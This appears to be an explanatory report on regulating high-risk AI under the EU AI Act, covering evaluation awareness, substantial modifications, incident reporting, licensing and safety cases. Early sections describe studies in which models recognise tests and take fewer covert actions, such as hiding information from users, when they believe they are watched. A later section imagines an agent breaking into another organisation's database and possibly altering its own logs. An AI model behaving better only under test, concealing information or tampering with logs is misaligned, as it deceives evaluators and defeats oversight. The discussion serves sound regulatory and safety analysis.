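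Volkswagen exploited this in about 11 million diesel cars. During an official emissions test, a car stands on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds while nobody turns the steering wheel. Volkswagen's software recognised these signs and switched the exhaust controls fully on. On the road it reduced them, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the discrepancy by fitting portable equipment to cars and driving them on roads. US authorities made the fraud public in 2015, and the EU began requiring on-road tests for new car models in 2017.

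AI models can recognise tests even if nobody has programmed them to. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to identify the tests. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. More capable models will probably do better unless evaluators make their tests more realistic.

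A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025), researchers at Apollo Research, OpenAI and elsewhere, trained OpenAI's model o3 to stop taking covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from its users. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across their tests, but the trained model also remarked more often in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. The model took fewer covert actions when the researchers altered this reasoning to treat the situation as a test, and more when they altered it to treat the situation as real. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

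The effect on a safety test is simple to calculate:

measured failure rate = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

Here *q* is the share of tests that the system recognises, *a* its failure rate when it recognises a test, and *b* its failure rate when it does not. Suppose the interview chatbot asks an improper question in 1 of every 100 real interviews, but recognises 90% of tests and never asks one in those. The assessor will measure a rate of 1 in 1,000, a tenth of the true figure. With 300,000 test interviews instead of 3,000, the assessor would only measure the wrong rate more precisely.

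Volkswagen's engineers knew about the deception, so investigators could look for emails, design documents and witnesses. An honest AI provider, however, may not know that its model behaves better under test, in which case neither its technical file nor an audit of its procedures would reveal the problem.

The risk also depends on the type of software. A simple ranking model scores every CV by the same calculation and has no representation of who is asking, so it cannot change its scoring for an assessor, although its provider could still give the assessor a different version. The risk is greater for a tool built on a large language model, which might recognise the test and respond differently. A thousand pairs of nearly identical CVs look very unlike a normal week's applications, and the model's training data may include descriptions of such experiments.

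Assessors could look inside the model. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic suppressed the internal signals that their model Claude Sonnet 4.5 used to represent being tested, and the model then misbehaved more in some tests. Such experiments need access to the model's parameters, which Annex VII allows only as a last resort. Assessors may need that access much earlier for systems built on large language models.

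Testing the tool during real use is the closest equivalent to driving on ordinary roads. With the employer's consent, an assessor could submit a few invented CVs each week through the normal application page, alongside real ones. Recruiters would have to remove any that reached the shortlist. The assessor could also compare the tool's logs from real hiring with its test results. If career gaps made no difference in the test, but applicants with gaps ranked 300 places lower in real use, the assessor would have to rule out other differences between the CVs before concluding that the test did not represent the product.

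## Changes and incidents after release

A conformity assessment covers a system as it was at the time of the assessment. Afterwards, the provider of the ranking tool may retrain it, employers may change its settings, and applicants may learn to write their CVs differently. The AI Act requires a new assessment after certain changes. It also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems in use and to report serious incidents.

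### What counts as a substantial modification

Under Article 3(23), a substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. The system then needs a new conformity assessment, even if it stays with its current user.

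The idea of a substantial change comes from product law. According to CERRE's summary of the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on the subject, a change is substantial if it takes a product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. Fitting a more powerful motor to a saw could qualify, because the old guard might not stop a broken blade at the higher speed. Replacing a worn blade with an identical one is maintenance. The manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests on anything the change didn't affect, so a second assessment can cost much less than the first.

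Deciding when a software change affects compliance is harder. The preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, sets a lower threshold than Article 3(23) because it includes any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. Under that wording, moving the ranking tool to new servers might require a new assessment even if every ranking stayed the same. A recital can't override an article, but a cautious lawyer would still worry about it. The Blue Guide's focus on new or greater risk suggests that improvements shouldn't count, but few changes to a ranking are improvements for everyone, because moving one applicant up moves another down.

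CERRE describes several changes a retailer might make to a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. It considers the change in the first row of this table likely to be substantial and does not decide whether the others are. The table's answers for those are inferences from the definition, and the Commission's forthcoming guidelines could change them.

| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
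| Also using the tool to choose employees for promotion, with attendance records and video analysis | Substantial, because it adds another listed use and untested data |
| Ranking applicants for every job in the company | Substantial if the assessment covered only shop jobs |
| Retraining on the last twelve months of applications | Not substantial if planned; otherwise it depends on how error rates shift between groups |
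| Changing the scoring weights through the provider's own settings menu | Not substantial within the range the provider tested |

Small updates can also add up. Suppose each monthly update widens the gap between the shares of men and women on the shortlist by 0.2 percentage points. No single update would seem substantial, but after two years the gap has grown by 4.8 points. CERRE suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check on whether a series of updates adds up to a substantial change, while noting the extra burden. One way to limit that burden would be to compare each new release with the version the provider originally assessed, instead of with last month's.

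### Changes planned in advance

A provider can avoid repeated assessments by planning its changes. The EU AI Act's definition of "substantial modification" excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned in the first assessment. Article 43(4) also expressly exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after release, if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them.

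American medical device law has a more developed version. In December 2022 Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device, and in December 2024 the agency published final guidance on such plans for AI software. The manufacturer can then make the approved changes without a new application. A plan has three parts, which for the ranking tool might look like this:

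- Description of the changes: the provider will retrain the tool every three months on the past year's applications. It will not add new kinds of data.
- Modification protocol: engineers test each new version on 3,000 CVs that they never use for training, and on 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only by a career gap. They release it only if it wrongly denies interviews to no more than 1 in 200 applicants and treats the gaps no worse than the assessed version did.
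- Impact assessment: the main danger is that the tool learns from its own shortlists, since employers interview few of the people it ranks low. The provider will therefore include CVs that recruiters picked at random.

The FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale, whereas the provider of a hiring tool approves its own. The Act doesn't specify how detailed a plan must be, so a provider could write that it "may update any part of the tool to improve performance" and later argue that it had planned every change. A sensible rule would recognise a plan only if it names the change, the test and the result that would stop the release.

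*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) calls it "practically untenable" to anticipate every permissible change, especially for generative AI. This is true of the changes themselves, but a plan can still limit their effects, because testing with the paired CVs will reveal a growing penalty for career gaps whatever the engineers changed.

### A triage system during an outbreak

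Ferrario uses an illustrative case to ask when a changed system stops being the same system. Software in a hospital's emergency department sorts patients into high and low priority to save as many years of life as possible. Annex III lists emergency triage, so the system is high-risk. A respiratory disease that mainly affects older people then breaks out, and over the next few weeks the provider and the hospital make a series of changes. The provider insists that the system is still the same because its accuracy is stable. Many clinicians disagree and want a full reassessment.

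The outbreak makes the patients differ from those in the software's training data, even though nobody has changed the software. Legally it is still the assessed system, because a substantial modification under Article 3(23) requires a change to the system itself. But it may have become much less accurate, and only monitoring would reveal that.

For about a month, the provider retrains the model every night on new hospital data. If the provider planned for this in its original documents and set limits on the results, the original assessment still covers each new version. Otherwise, coverage depends on whether retraining affected compliance, and somebody would have to test perhaps thirty versions to find out.

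**New fairness constraints.** The provider changes the model to reduce differences between age groups. Suppose the software used to miss 9% of seriously ill patients over 75 and 1% of younger ones, and now misses 5% of each. If the groups are the same size, the average stays at 5%, so the provider can truthfully report stable accuracy. But the change moves risk from older patients to younger ones. Unless the provider planned for it, this is probably a substantial modification, even though many people would consider the new version fairer.

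The provider also adds explanations such as "if the patient were ten years older, the priority would be high". Reviewers later find that these have become circular and no longer help staff explain decisions to families. This may also affect compliance, because Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interpret the output.

The hospital's engineers modify the system through an interface that the provider supplied but does not closely supervise. If their edits amount to a substantial modification, the hospital becomes the provider of its version. Like an employer that repurposes an assistant, the hospital has no clear duty to tell the original provider about the edits. The hospital and the original provider were both changing the system in the same month, so unless they logged every version, they may not be able to tell whose change caused the faulty explanations.

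The provider has licensed the software to twelve institutions. If a patient dies after a wrong classification at one of them, the other eleven need to know whether they have the same system. Ferrario points out that the Act gives no criterion for deciding this where no product law applies.

Ferrario's own test treats a system as the same if it keeps its function, its commitments on matters such as fairness and explanation, and the overall level at which it meets them. By this test, the triage system is no longer the one that was assessed, unless the provider planned the changes and the drop in performance is too small to change the measured level. Ferrario would combine accuracy, safety, fairness and other measures into one score, and consider a new assessment when the score falls into a lower band. Using bands would prevent false alarms over tiny fluctuations, but a single score could let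 better accuracy make up for worse discrimination, which discrimination law doesn't allow. A separate minimum for each measure would be safer.

The clinicians have the stronger legal case, but stopping all changes during an outbreak could kill patients for whom the old model gives wrong results. Article 46 lets an authority permit the use of a high-risk system before its assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life. Planning for an outbreak in the first assessment would be better, since a sudden change in the mix of patients is one of the more predictable events in an emergency department.

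### When a supplier changes the model

Many software companies rent a general-purpose model instead of training their own. Suppose the ranking tool sends each CV to such a model, and the supplier replaces it with a newer version under the same name. Applicants could then get different scores even though the provider has not changed its code.

Article 3(23) refers to a change to an AI system without specifying who makes it. The model is part of the ranking tool, so the better reading is that the tool has changed and its provider must check whether it still complies. Otherwise a company could avoid reassessment by renting its model. Article 25(1)(b) covers any third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system, so read literally, it might even make the model's supplier the provider of the tool. That would be an odd result for a supplier that has thousands of customers and has never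 seen most of their products.

The practical solution is a contract. Article 25(4) already requires a written agreement between the provider and its suppliers. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council added AI models to the supplies this covers and made breaches punishable by fines. The provider could ask for a fixed version of the model, notice before the supplier retires it, and time to test the replacement. It could also submit the same hundred CVs every morning and look for sudden changes in their scores, after measuring how much the scores vary by chance.

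A change in one product can make another less safe. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery and a second program uses that estimate to set its alarms after surgery. If the first company recalibrates its program under a proper plan, the second program may raise some alarms too late, even though nobody has modified it. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, monitoring must, where relevant, cover interaction with other AI systems. But CERRE says the Act contains little about how companies should tell each other about changes.

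### Systems already on the market

A ranking tool that first goes on sale before 2 December 2027 stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. The original preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. This equivalence is hard to apply to an old tool because the tool never had a first assessment, so there is no plan to compare the change with and no established compliance for it to affect.

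The preamble to the July amendments doesn't settle whether further copies stay exempt after a provider fixes a minor bug. It exempts them as long as the design "remains unchanged", but ends the exemption only after a "significant change".

The exemption spares companies from rebuilding products that were lawful at release, but it can also discourage repairs. Suppose a provider discovers in 2028 that its exempt tool marks down women with career gaps. Retraining the tool would cost €30,000, and full compliance with the Act would cost €100,000. If authorities regard the retraining as a significant change, the repair costs €130,000, whereas leaving the fault alone costs nothing under the Act. Discrimination law and unhappy customers may still give the provider a reason to fix the tool, but only if someone else discovers the fault.

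That is less likely because the exemption covers almost the whole Act, including the duties to monitor and report. Authorities may therefore know least about the tools that providers built before the rules. Aviation authorities also let old designs fly under older rules, but they can order every owner to fix a known fault. Legislators could have reduced the problem by letting providers keep the exemption when they change a tool only to correct a known fault.

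### Duties to monitor and report

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance "actively and systematically" throughout its life, so waiting for complaints is not enough. The Commission was supposed to adopt a binding template for these plans, but the July amendments replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027.

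Article 73 covers serious incidents. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives these deadlines, which run from the moment the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

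| Incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms the shared interests of people in several member states. The three deadlines match those in the Medical Devices Regulation.

The provider must report sooner if it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. It may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate and correct the problem, but must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures.

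Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since 2 August 2026 because the July amendments did not postpone them. However, they cover only high-risk systems, and the amendments did postpone the article that defines that class, so providers of hiring tools probably have nothing to report before December 2027. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) opened a consultation in September 2025, but the Commission does not appear to have published a final version.

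### How aviation and medicine learn from incidents

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

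The Federal Aviation Administration started a programme for reporting safety problems in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took it over the following year. NASA removes names from the reports, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. EU law now requires aviation staff to report certain events within 72 hours and generally protects them from punishment, except for deliberate or grossly negligent acts. When an aircraft crashes, a separate body investigates to find the causes, not to assign blame.

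Medicines regulators built their schemes for reporting side effects after thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe malformations in thousands of babies. In 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia independently suspected the drug was the cause. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964 so that doctors could report suspected side effects without having to prove that a drug caused them. Drug companies must now report serious suspected reactions to an EU database within 15 days, and analysts search the pooled reports for patterns.

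Such schemes work best when the harm is unusual. Before thalidomide, a doctor might have gone years without seeing a baby with such malformations, so several cases in a short time were alarming. The painkiller Vioxx, by contrast, increased the risk of heart attacks, which were already common, so a doctor whose elderly patient had one had little reason to blame an arthritis pill. The harm became clear only when a trial compared patients on Vioxx with patients on a placebo. Of about 1,300 patients in each group, 46 on Vioxx and 26 on the placebo had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, and Merck withdrew the drug in 2004.

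### Whether anyone would notice the tool's bias

A biased ranking tool resembles Vioxx more than thalidomide, since most applicants get rejected anyway. It lacks most of what makes the older schemes work:

| | Aviation | Medicines | Ranking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | A crash or a near miss | An illness or a death | A rejection like thousands of others |
| Likely reporter | The crew | A doctor or patient | Nobody who sees only one result |
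| Protection from blame | Anonymity and limited immunity | The reporter is seldom at fault | Little, since companies would report their own possible breach |
| Investigator | An independent accident board | A medicines agency | The provider, then an authority that can fine it |

The Act offers only modest protection to a company that reports itself. Authorities can take self-reporting into account when they set a fine, but they may still impose one, and rejected applicants could use the company's findings in court. An engineer who reports the company has better protection under EU whistleblower law.

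The bias would show up only in pooled data. Suppose the tool shortlists 5% of men and 4% of women who apply for similar jobs. The number of people needed in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference, at the usual 5% level of significance, is roughly:

*n* ≈ 8 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With *p*₁ = 0.05 and *p*₂ = 0.04, this gives about 6,900 men and 6,900 women. An employer with 4,000 applicants a year, half of them women, would need almost three and a half years to collect that many. The provider, with 40,000 applicants a year across all its customers, would need about four months.

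The provider is therefore in the best position to detect the bias, but it depends on deployers for data. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, so the provider should write a reporting duty into its contracts with them. The Act requires companies to keep logs for only six months, and an employer that then deletes them will never have enough to detect the bias.

Checking for bias by ethnicity, religion or disability is harder. Article 4a lets providers and deployers use such sensitive data to detect bias under strict conditions, one of which is that no other party may access the data. An employer therefore can't send its applicants' ethnicity to the provider. It could instead count how many people from each group applied and how many were shortlisted, and send only the totals. If the groups are large enough, the totals don't identify anyone, and the provider can add them up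 across employers.

Outsiders could also find the bias, though with more difficulty. A national equality body can request documents through the market surveillance authority, but only those created or kept under the Act, which may not include selection rates if nobody calculated them. Researchers could test the tool with paired CVs if they had access to it. A trade union could collect explanations from hundreds of rejected applicants, but it would also need data on the people who got interviews.

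Even a provider that finds the gap may not know whether to report it. A difference in selection rates isn't automatically a breach of the law, and lawyers could argue for months about whether the employer can justify it. If the tool is on sale in several countries, the gap might amount to a widespread infringement, and the provider could have to report it within two days, even though the bias took four months to detect. A provider that never checks for bias has nothing to report, although an authority could fine it for neglecting Article 72. The final guidance could help by stating how large an unexplained difference must be before a provider has to report it.

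### Incidents with AI agents

An AI agent can harm people who have no dealings with its developer. For example, an agent might break into another organisation's database while its developer is testing it. The organisation may notice the intrusion but be unable to tell that an AI agent was responsible, so the developer's logs may be the only evidence of the cause. Those logs must be beyond the agent's control, or the agent could alter or delete them.

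Article 73 would probably not cover such a break-in, because it applies to high-risk systems on the EU market, and an agent still being tested is not on the market. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission's draft guidance doesn't address the separate reporting duty for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

California and New York have set deadlines for developers of frontier models to report incidents. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) gives the deadlines as 15 days in California, where the law has applied since January 2026, and 72 hours in New York, where the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws cover only "critical safety incidents". California's definition centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a data breach with minor direct effects might not qualify. Neither law would cover the provider of the ranking tool unless it also developed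 frontier models.

The shorter deadline helps less than it may appear to:

total delay = time to detect + time to report

Suppose the agent breaks into the database on 10 June and its developer discovers this 83 days later, on 1 September. With a 15-day reporting deadline, the authority hears within 98 days of the break-in. With a 72-hour deadline, it hears within 86 days, only 12% sooner. If the developer searched its agents' logs every week for attempts to get round restrictions, and the search found the break-in, the authority would know within 22 days even with the 15-day deadline. The organisation that owns the database would need to know at least as soon, because it has to close the security gap and warn the people whose records the agent may have read.

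## Prior approval and the burden of proof

Monitoring and incident reports reveal faults only after a system is in use, when someone may already have lost a job or been killed. Under a licensing regime, the provider would have to persuade a public authority that its system was safe enough before selling it. Regulators of medicines, aircraft designs and nuclear plants work this way, and some researchers and politicians want the same for AI.

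### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof is the duty to supply convincing evidence, and whoever has it loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the provider of the ranking tool has tested it on only 200 pairs of CVs. The CVs with a career gap ranked slightly lower, but chance could explain the difference. What happens next depends on the type of law:

| | Free sale with liability | Declared conformity | Prior approval |
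|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Most software | Saws, toys, hiring tools under the AI Act | Medicines, aircraft designs, nuclear plants |
| Who must prove what | The injured person, that someone is legally responsible for the harm | The provider, that the product meets set requirements | The company, that the product is safe enough |
| When | After the harm | Before sale in its own files, and to an authority on request | Before sale, to the regulator |
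| If the evidence is inconclusive | The claim fails | The tool may be on sale for years before anyone objects | The tool stays off the market |

A rejected job applicant couldn't rely on EU product liability law, which covers injuries, damaged property and lost data but not missing out on an interview. Discrimination law helps her more. She first has to find and establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the employer then has to show that there was none.

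Article 43 requires an outside assessment for a few AI systems. This is closer to approval, but the assessor only checks whether a system meets the Act's requirements, whereas a medicines regulator also decides whether a product's benefits justify its risks.

*An FDA for AI* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as mandatory testing and a veto that depends on the results. A company tests more than it otherwise would because the regulator is harder to satisfy than its own managers. It also has a reason to stay honest, since it will need the same regulator's approval for its next product. It can't save money by skipping a bias test, because it can't sell anything until it has done one.

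### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle concerns possible harms that science has not yet confirmed. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener distinguishes weak, middle and strong versions, which roughly match the table's columns.

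In the weak version of the precautionary principle, uncertainty doesn't excuse inaction, so a government may act before it has proof of harm. Free sale is compatible with this if an authority can withdraw a product on incomplete evidence. In the middle version, uncertainty is itself a reason to take precautions. Declared conformity reflects this, because every provider of a hiring tool must test for bias even if nobody has shown that its tool is biased. In the strong version, whoever wants to do something risky must first show that it is safe, as prior approval requires.

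Cass Sunstein, another legal scholar, objects that the strong version can forbid every option, including doing nothing. If a regulator keeps the ranking tool off the market, recruiters will go on reading CVs themselves, and they discriminate too. Carpenter and Ezell likewise warn against choosing the strictest rule merely because someone can imagine a terrible outcome. The strong version therefore makes sense only if it requires the company to show that its product is safer than what people would use without it, or that its benefits justify the extra risk.

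### The case for licensing AI

Andrew Tutt, then a lawyer at the US Department of Justice, made an early case for licensing in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). He argues that lawsuits work badly against machine-learning systems because few people can judge how these systems work, responsibility is hard to trace, and some failures could be very severe. He proposes a federal agency, modelled on the FDA, that would approve certain systems only after their makers showed that the systems were safe and effective for their intended use. The makers would also have to guard against harmful misuse.

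Tutt's main evidence comes from the history of medicines. In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical used in antifreeze, to make it taste better to children. The company had not tested the mixture for toxicity, and the law did not require it to. More than 100 people died, most of them children, and in 1938 Congress required new drugs to be reviewed before sale. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States, but the FDA doubted its evidence and delayed approval for a year, by which time doctors abroad had discovered that the drug caused malformations. Tutt wants legislators to create the AI agency before a similar disaster, because the technology is moving so fast that regulation could go from being too early to being too late almost at once.

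These cases show that review can prevent disasters, but they are a biased sample because the children whom thalidomide harmed are easier to identify and remember than the patients who died waiting for a good drug.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, interviewed 20 experts for *Safe before sale* (2023), its report on applying the FDA's methods to large general-purpose models. The report finds that these models are at least as complex as the FDA's highest-risk medical devices, and more novel. It recommends one approval before a company releases such a model and another before anyone uses it in a high-risk product. A ranking tool built on a general-purpose model could therefore need both approvals.

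More recent proposals mostly concern the most capable models:

- In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that developers submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. The scheme would start as voluntary and later become a condition of release in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.
- In October the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called for FDA-style approval, as Shibu (2026), in *He Helped Create Modern AI*, reported. Hinton pointed out that a drug company spends about a billion dollars on persuading the FDA and said AI companies should face at least as much, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026).
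- A bill in Congress would require a federal permit even to work on "advanced" AI, a term that a new department would define. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that the worst offenders could get 20 years in prison.
- On 4 December the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act* proposed independent safety testing before companies use or release certain systems, and a ban on the most dangerous ones.

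The permit bill goes further than medicines law by covering development as well as sale. One reason to cover development, according to Carpenter and Ezell, is that a drug that a company abandons usually sits harmlessly on a shelf, but someone could steal an unreleased model and use it.

None of these later proposals would help job applicants much. Even Tutt (2016), in an early summary of the idea, reserved trials before sale for complex systems that could endanger health and safety, such as self-driving cars.

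### The case against

A regulator needs to know what counts as passing. A cancer drug trial might measure how many patients are alive after five years, but experts at the Council on Foreign Relations find no settled science for assessing the most capable AI models. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026), the data scientist Ben Lorica, who would rather apply existing laws sector by sector, asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model was safe enough.

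Medicines regulators sometimes accept a substitute for the outcome they care about if they can measure it sooner, such as whether a tumour shrinks. If regulators judged a hiring tool by the obvious substitute, how often it agrees with experienced recruiters, a tool that had learned the recruiters' prejudices would pass easily.

AI products also change faster than drugs. A molecule stays the same after approval, so evidence from one patient applies to the next. If a provider updates its tool every week and a review takes 30 days, four newer versions exist by the time the regulator decides. Regulators can solve part of this problem by approving a plan for future changes, as the FDA does for some medical software, but only for changes that can be tested against a fixed limit.

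Expertise is also scarce, and much of it is in the companies the regulator would supervise. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell, and no AI regulator has anything similar. Even the FDA struggles to follow up its decisions. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs it approved in 2008, but had completed only 26 five years later. *Safe before sale* recommends funding an AI regulator at least as well as aviation and nuclear regulators, partly through fees on large developers. Britain's aviation regulator had more than 1,000 staff and its nuclear regulator around 700.

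Licensing also favours large companies. If approval costs €2 million, a provider with 5,000 customers pays €400 per customer, while one with 50 pays €40,000. *Safe before sale* acknowledges this and suggests lighter requirements for small companies with few users. Lighter requirements suit a café's ranking tool better than a model that could help someone attack a power grid, because a small company's model could be just as dangerous as a large company's.

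Finally, people lose the benefits of a good product while they wait. If a review would catch every harmful system, it is worth the delay when:

*q* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *B* × *T*

Here *q* is the probability that the system is harmful, *H* the harm it would do before anyone stopped it, *B* the yearly benefit of a good system, and *T* the length of the review in years. Suppose a good diagnostic tool saves 200 lives a year and a bad one would cause 1,000 deaths before anyone stopped it. A six-month review is worthwhile only if more than about 9% of such tools are bad. With a 30-day review, the threshold falls to 1.6%. If the ranking tool is delayed, employers mainly lose some of their recruiters' time, so this objection is weaker for hiring than for medicine.

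More funding could fix much of the staff shortage and reduce the disadvantage for small companies, but regulators still wouldn't know what a good hiring tool is.

### Permission without a procedure

In June 2026 the United States briefly required permission for two AI models but had no settled process for granting it. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes the episode. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way to bypass the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting down both models for everyone, and public access to Fable 5 did not return until 30 June. According to Anthropic, the department's letter did not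 specify the security concern.

Opponents of licensing can cite this as an example of what officials do with a veto. Rasser draws the opposite conclusion and wants Congress to create an agency with a standard procedure and proportionate remedies. Without one, he argues, officials can shut down one company's product because of another company's untested claim. His argument is convincing but incomplete. A procedure would have made the decision orderly, but the officials would still have needed a way to tell how dangerous the flaw was.

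### Which AI uses resemble a drug trial

A drug trial is informative because it has a defined condition, a comparison group and a measured outcome. Researchers recruit people with the same illness, so the result applies to others who have it. They give the drug to a random half, so that the groups differ only in the treatment. They decide in advance what to count, such as deaths within five years, so that nobody can pick a flattering result afterwards.

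Some diagnostic tools fit this model well. In a Swedish trial that began in 2021, researchers randomly assigned about 80,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. The first results, published in 2023, showed that screening found 244 cancers with AI and 203 without it, and that radiologists had 44% fewer scans to read when they used AI. Finding more cancers does not necessarily help patients, since some would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also planned to count cancers that appeared between screenings.

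| AI use | Defined task | Comparison group | Measured outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in mammograms | Yes | Women whose scans doctors read unaided | Cancers found, and cancers that appear later |
| Scoring loan applicants | Yes | Applicants assessed by the old method | Repayment, if the lender also accepts some people with low scores |
| Ranking job applicants | Partly, because every job differs | Applicants assessed by unaided recruiters | Interview rates for each group, but no agreed measure of merit |
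| General assistant | No | Unclear | None that covers all its uses |

An employer could run a partial trial of the ranking tool by randomly sending half of its 4,000 applications to the tool and half to recruiters, then comparing how many women with career gaps got interviews. That would show whether the tool treated these women worse than the recruiters did, but not who deserved an interview. The result also might not apply to a hospital hiring nurses.

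This supports the view of the AI Now Institute (2024), an American research organisation, that FDA-style review works best for finished applications and may be intractable for general-purpose models. The Ada Lovelace Institute prefers to start with the model because its faults can spread to every product built on it. A regulator can run trials on a general model for one danger at a time. For example, it could ask two groups of novices to break into a test network, one with the model's help and one without. If the group with help did no better, that would justify approving the model's release as far as hacking is concerned, but it would not show that the model ranks applicants fairly.

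### How a safety case works

Where no standard trial exists, a regulator can ask the company to explain why its system is safe and then look for flaws in the explanation. Engineers call this a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Feakins and colleagues date its formal introduction to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. The operator of a British nuclear plant writes the case, and the regulator examines it before allowing important stages such as starting the reactor. The operator must keep the case up to date and usually carries out a full review every ten years.

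Britain extended the safety case requirement to offshore oil and gas in 1992, four years after fires and explosions on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator has to argue that people on the platform could shelter from fire and smoke long enough to escape, because meeting a fixed rule on the thickness of fire walls wouldn't show whether that particular crew would survive. It may not run the platform until the regulator has accepted the case. Railway companies in Britain had to write safety cases from 1994 until safety certificates replaced them in 2006, but engineers still write safety cases for signalling equipment.

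The provider of the ranking tool might start from this overall claim: "The tool is acceptably safe for ranking applicants for warehouse and shop jobs in Germany, if recruiters also read a random sample of low-ranked CVs." It would then break the claim into parts:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Where a regulator would press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career gaps do not lower an applicant's rank | The tool learned from job-related test results, and paired CVs would reveal any remaining penalty | Training records; results for 1,000 pairs | Real applicants with gaps also differ in other ways, such as part-time work |
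| The tool wrongly rejects fewer people than recruiters do | Independent assessors judged the same CVs without seeing either decision | Error rates for each group | The assessors may share the recruiters' prejudices |
| Employers will catch remaining errors | Random samples include people whom the tool ranked low | Reports from a six-month pilot | Busy recruiters may stop reading the samples |
| The first three claims stay true after updates | No version goes on sale until it passes the same tests | Release records | Applicants may change even if the tool does not |

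The argument column matters most. If a system ranks both CVs equally in each of a thousand test pairs, the provider still has to explain why those pairs resemble real applicants before the result can show how the system will treat them. A regulator that rejects the explanation can ask for different evidence, even though no law sets a pass mark.

### How AI safety cases depart from established practice

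Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies, and Britain's AI Security Institute made them a research priority in 2024. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering and law, think this work has borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method.

Their main complaint is that developers argue for safety only at release, whereas the established practice is to maintain a safety case from the first design until the system is retired. A developer that starts late can no longer argue from its choice of training data or design, and if the case fails, the developer has an expensive model that it badly wants to sell.

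They also criticise the content of the proposed safety cases. In one template, a claim that a model poses no new risk of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Another proposal would turn successful arguments into fixed standards, although a safety case is meant to fit one system in one setting. One influential paper counts only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, a threshold that discrimination by a hiring tool would never reach.

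Feakins and colleagues also object to separate cases for separate stages, such as one for a model's initial training, because decisions at one stage affect the others. But separate cases are harder to avoid than they suggest. A provider that rents its model from another company can't make claims about training it never saw, so it would need the supplier's own case and the right to question it.

### The Nimrod inquiry

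On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a hot pipe, a hazard that had been in the design for decades. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before.

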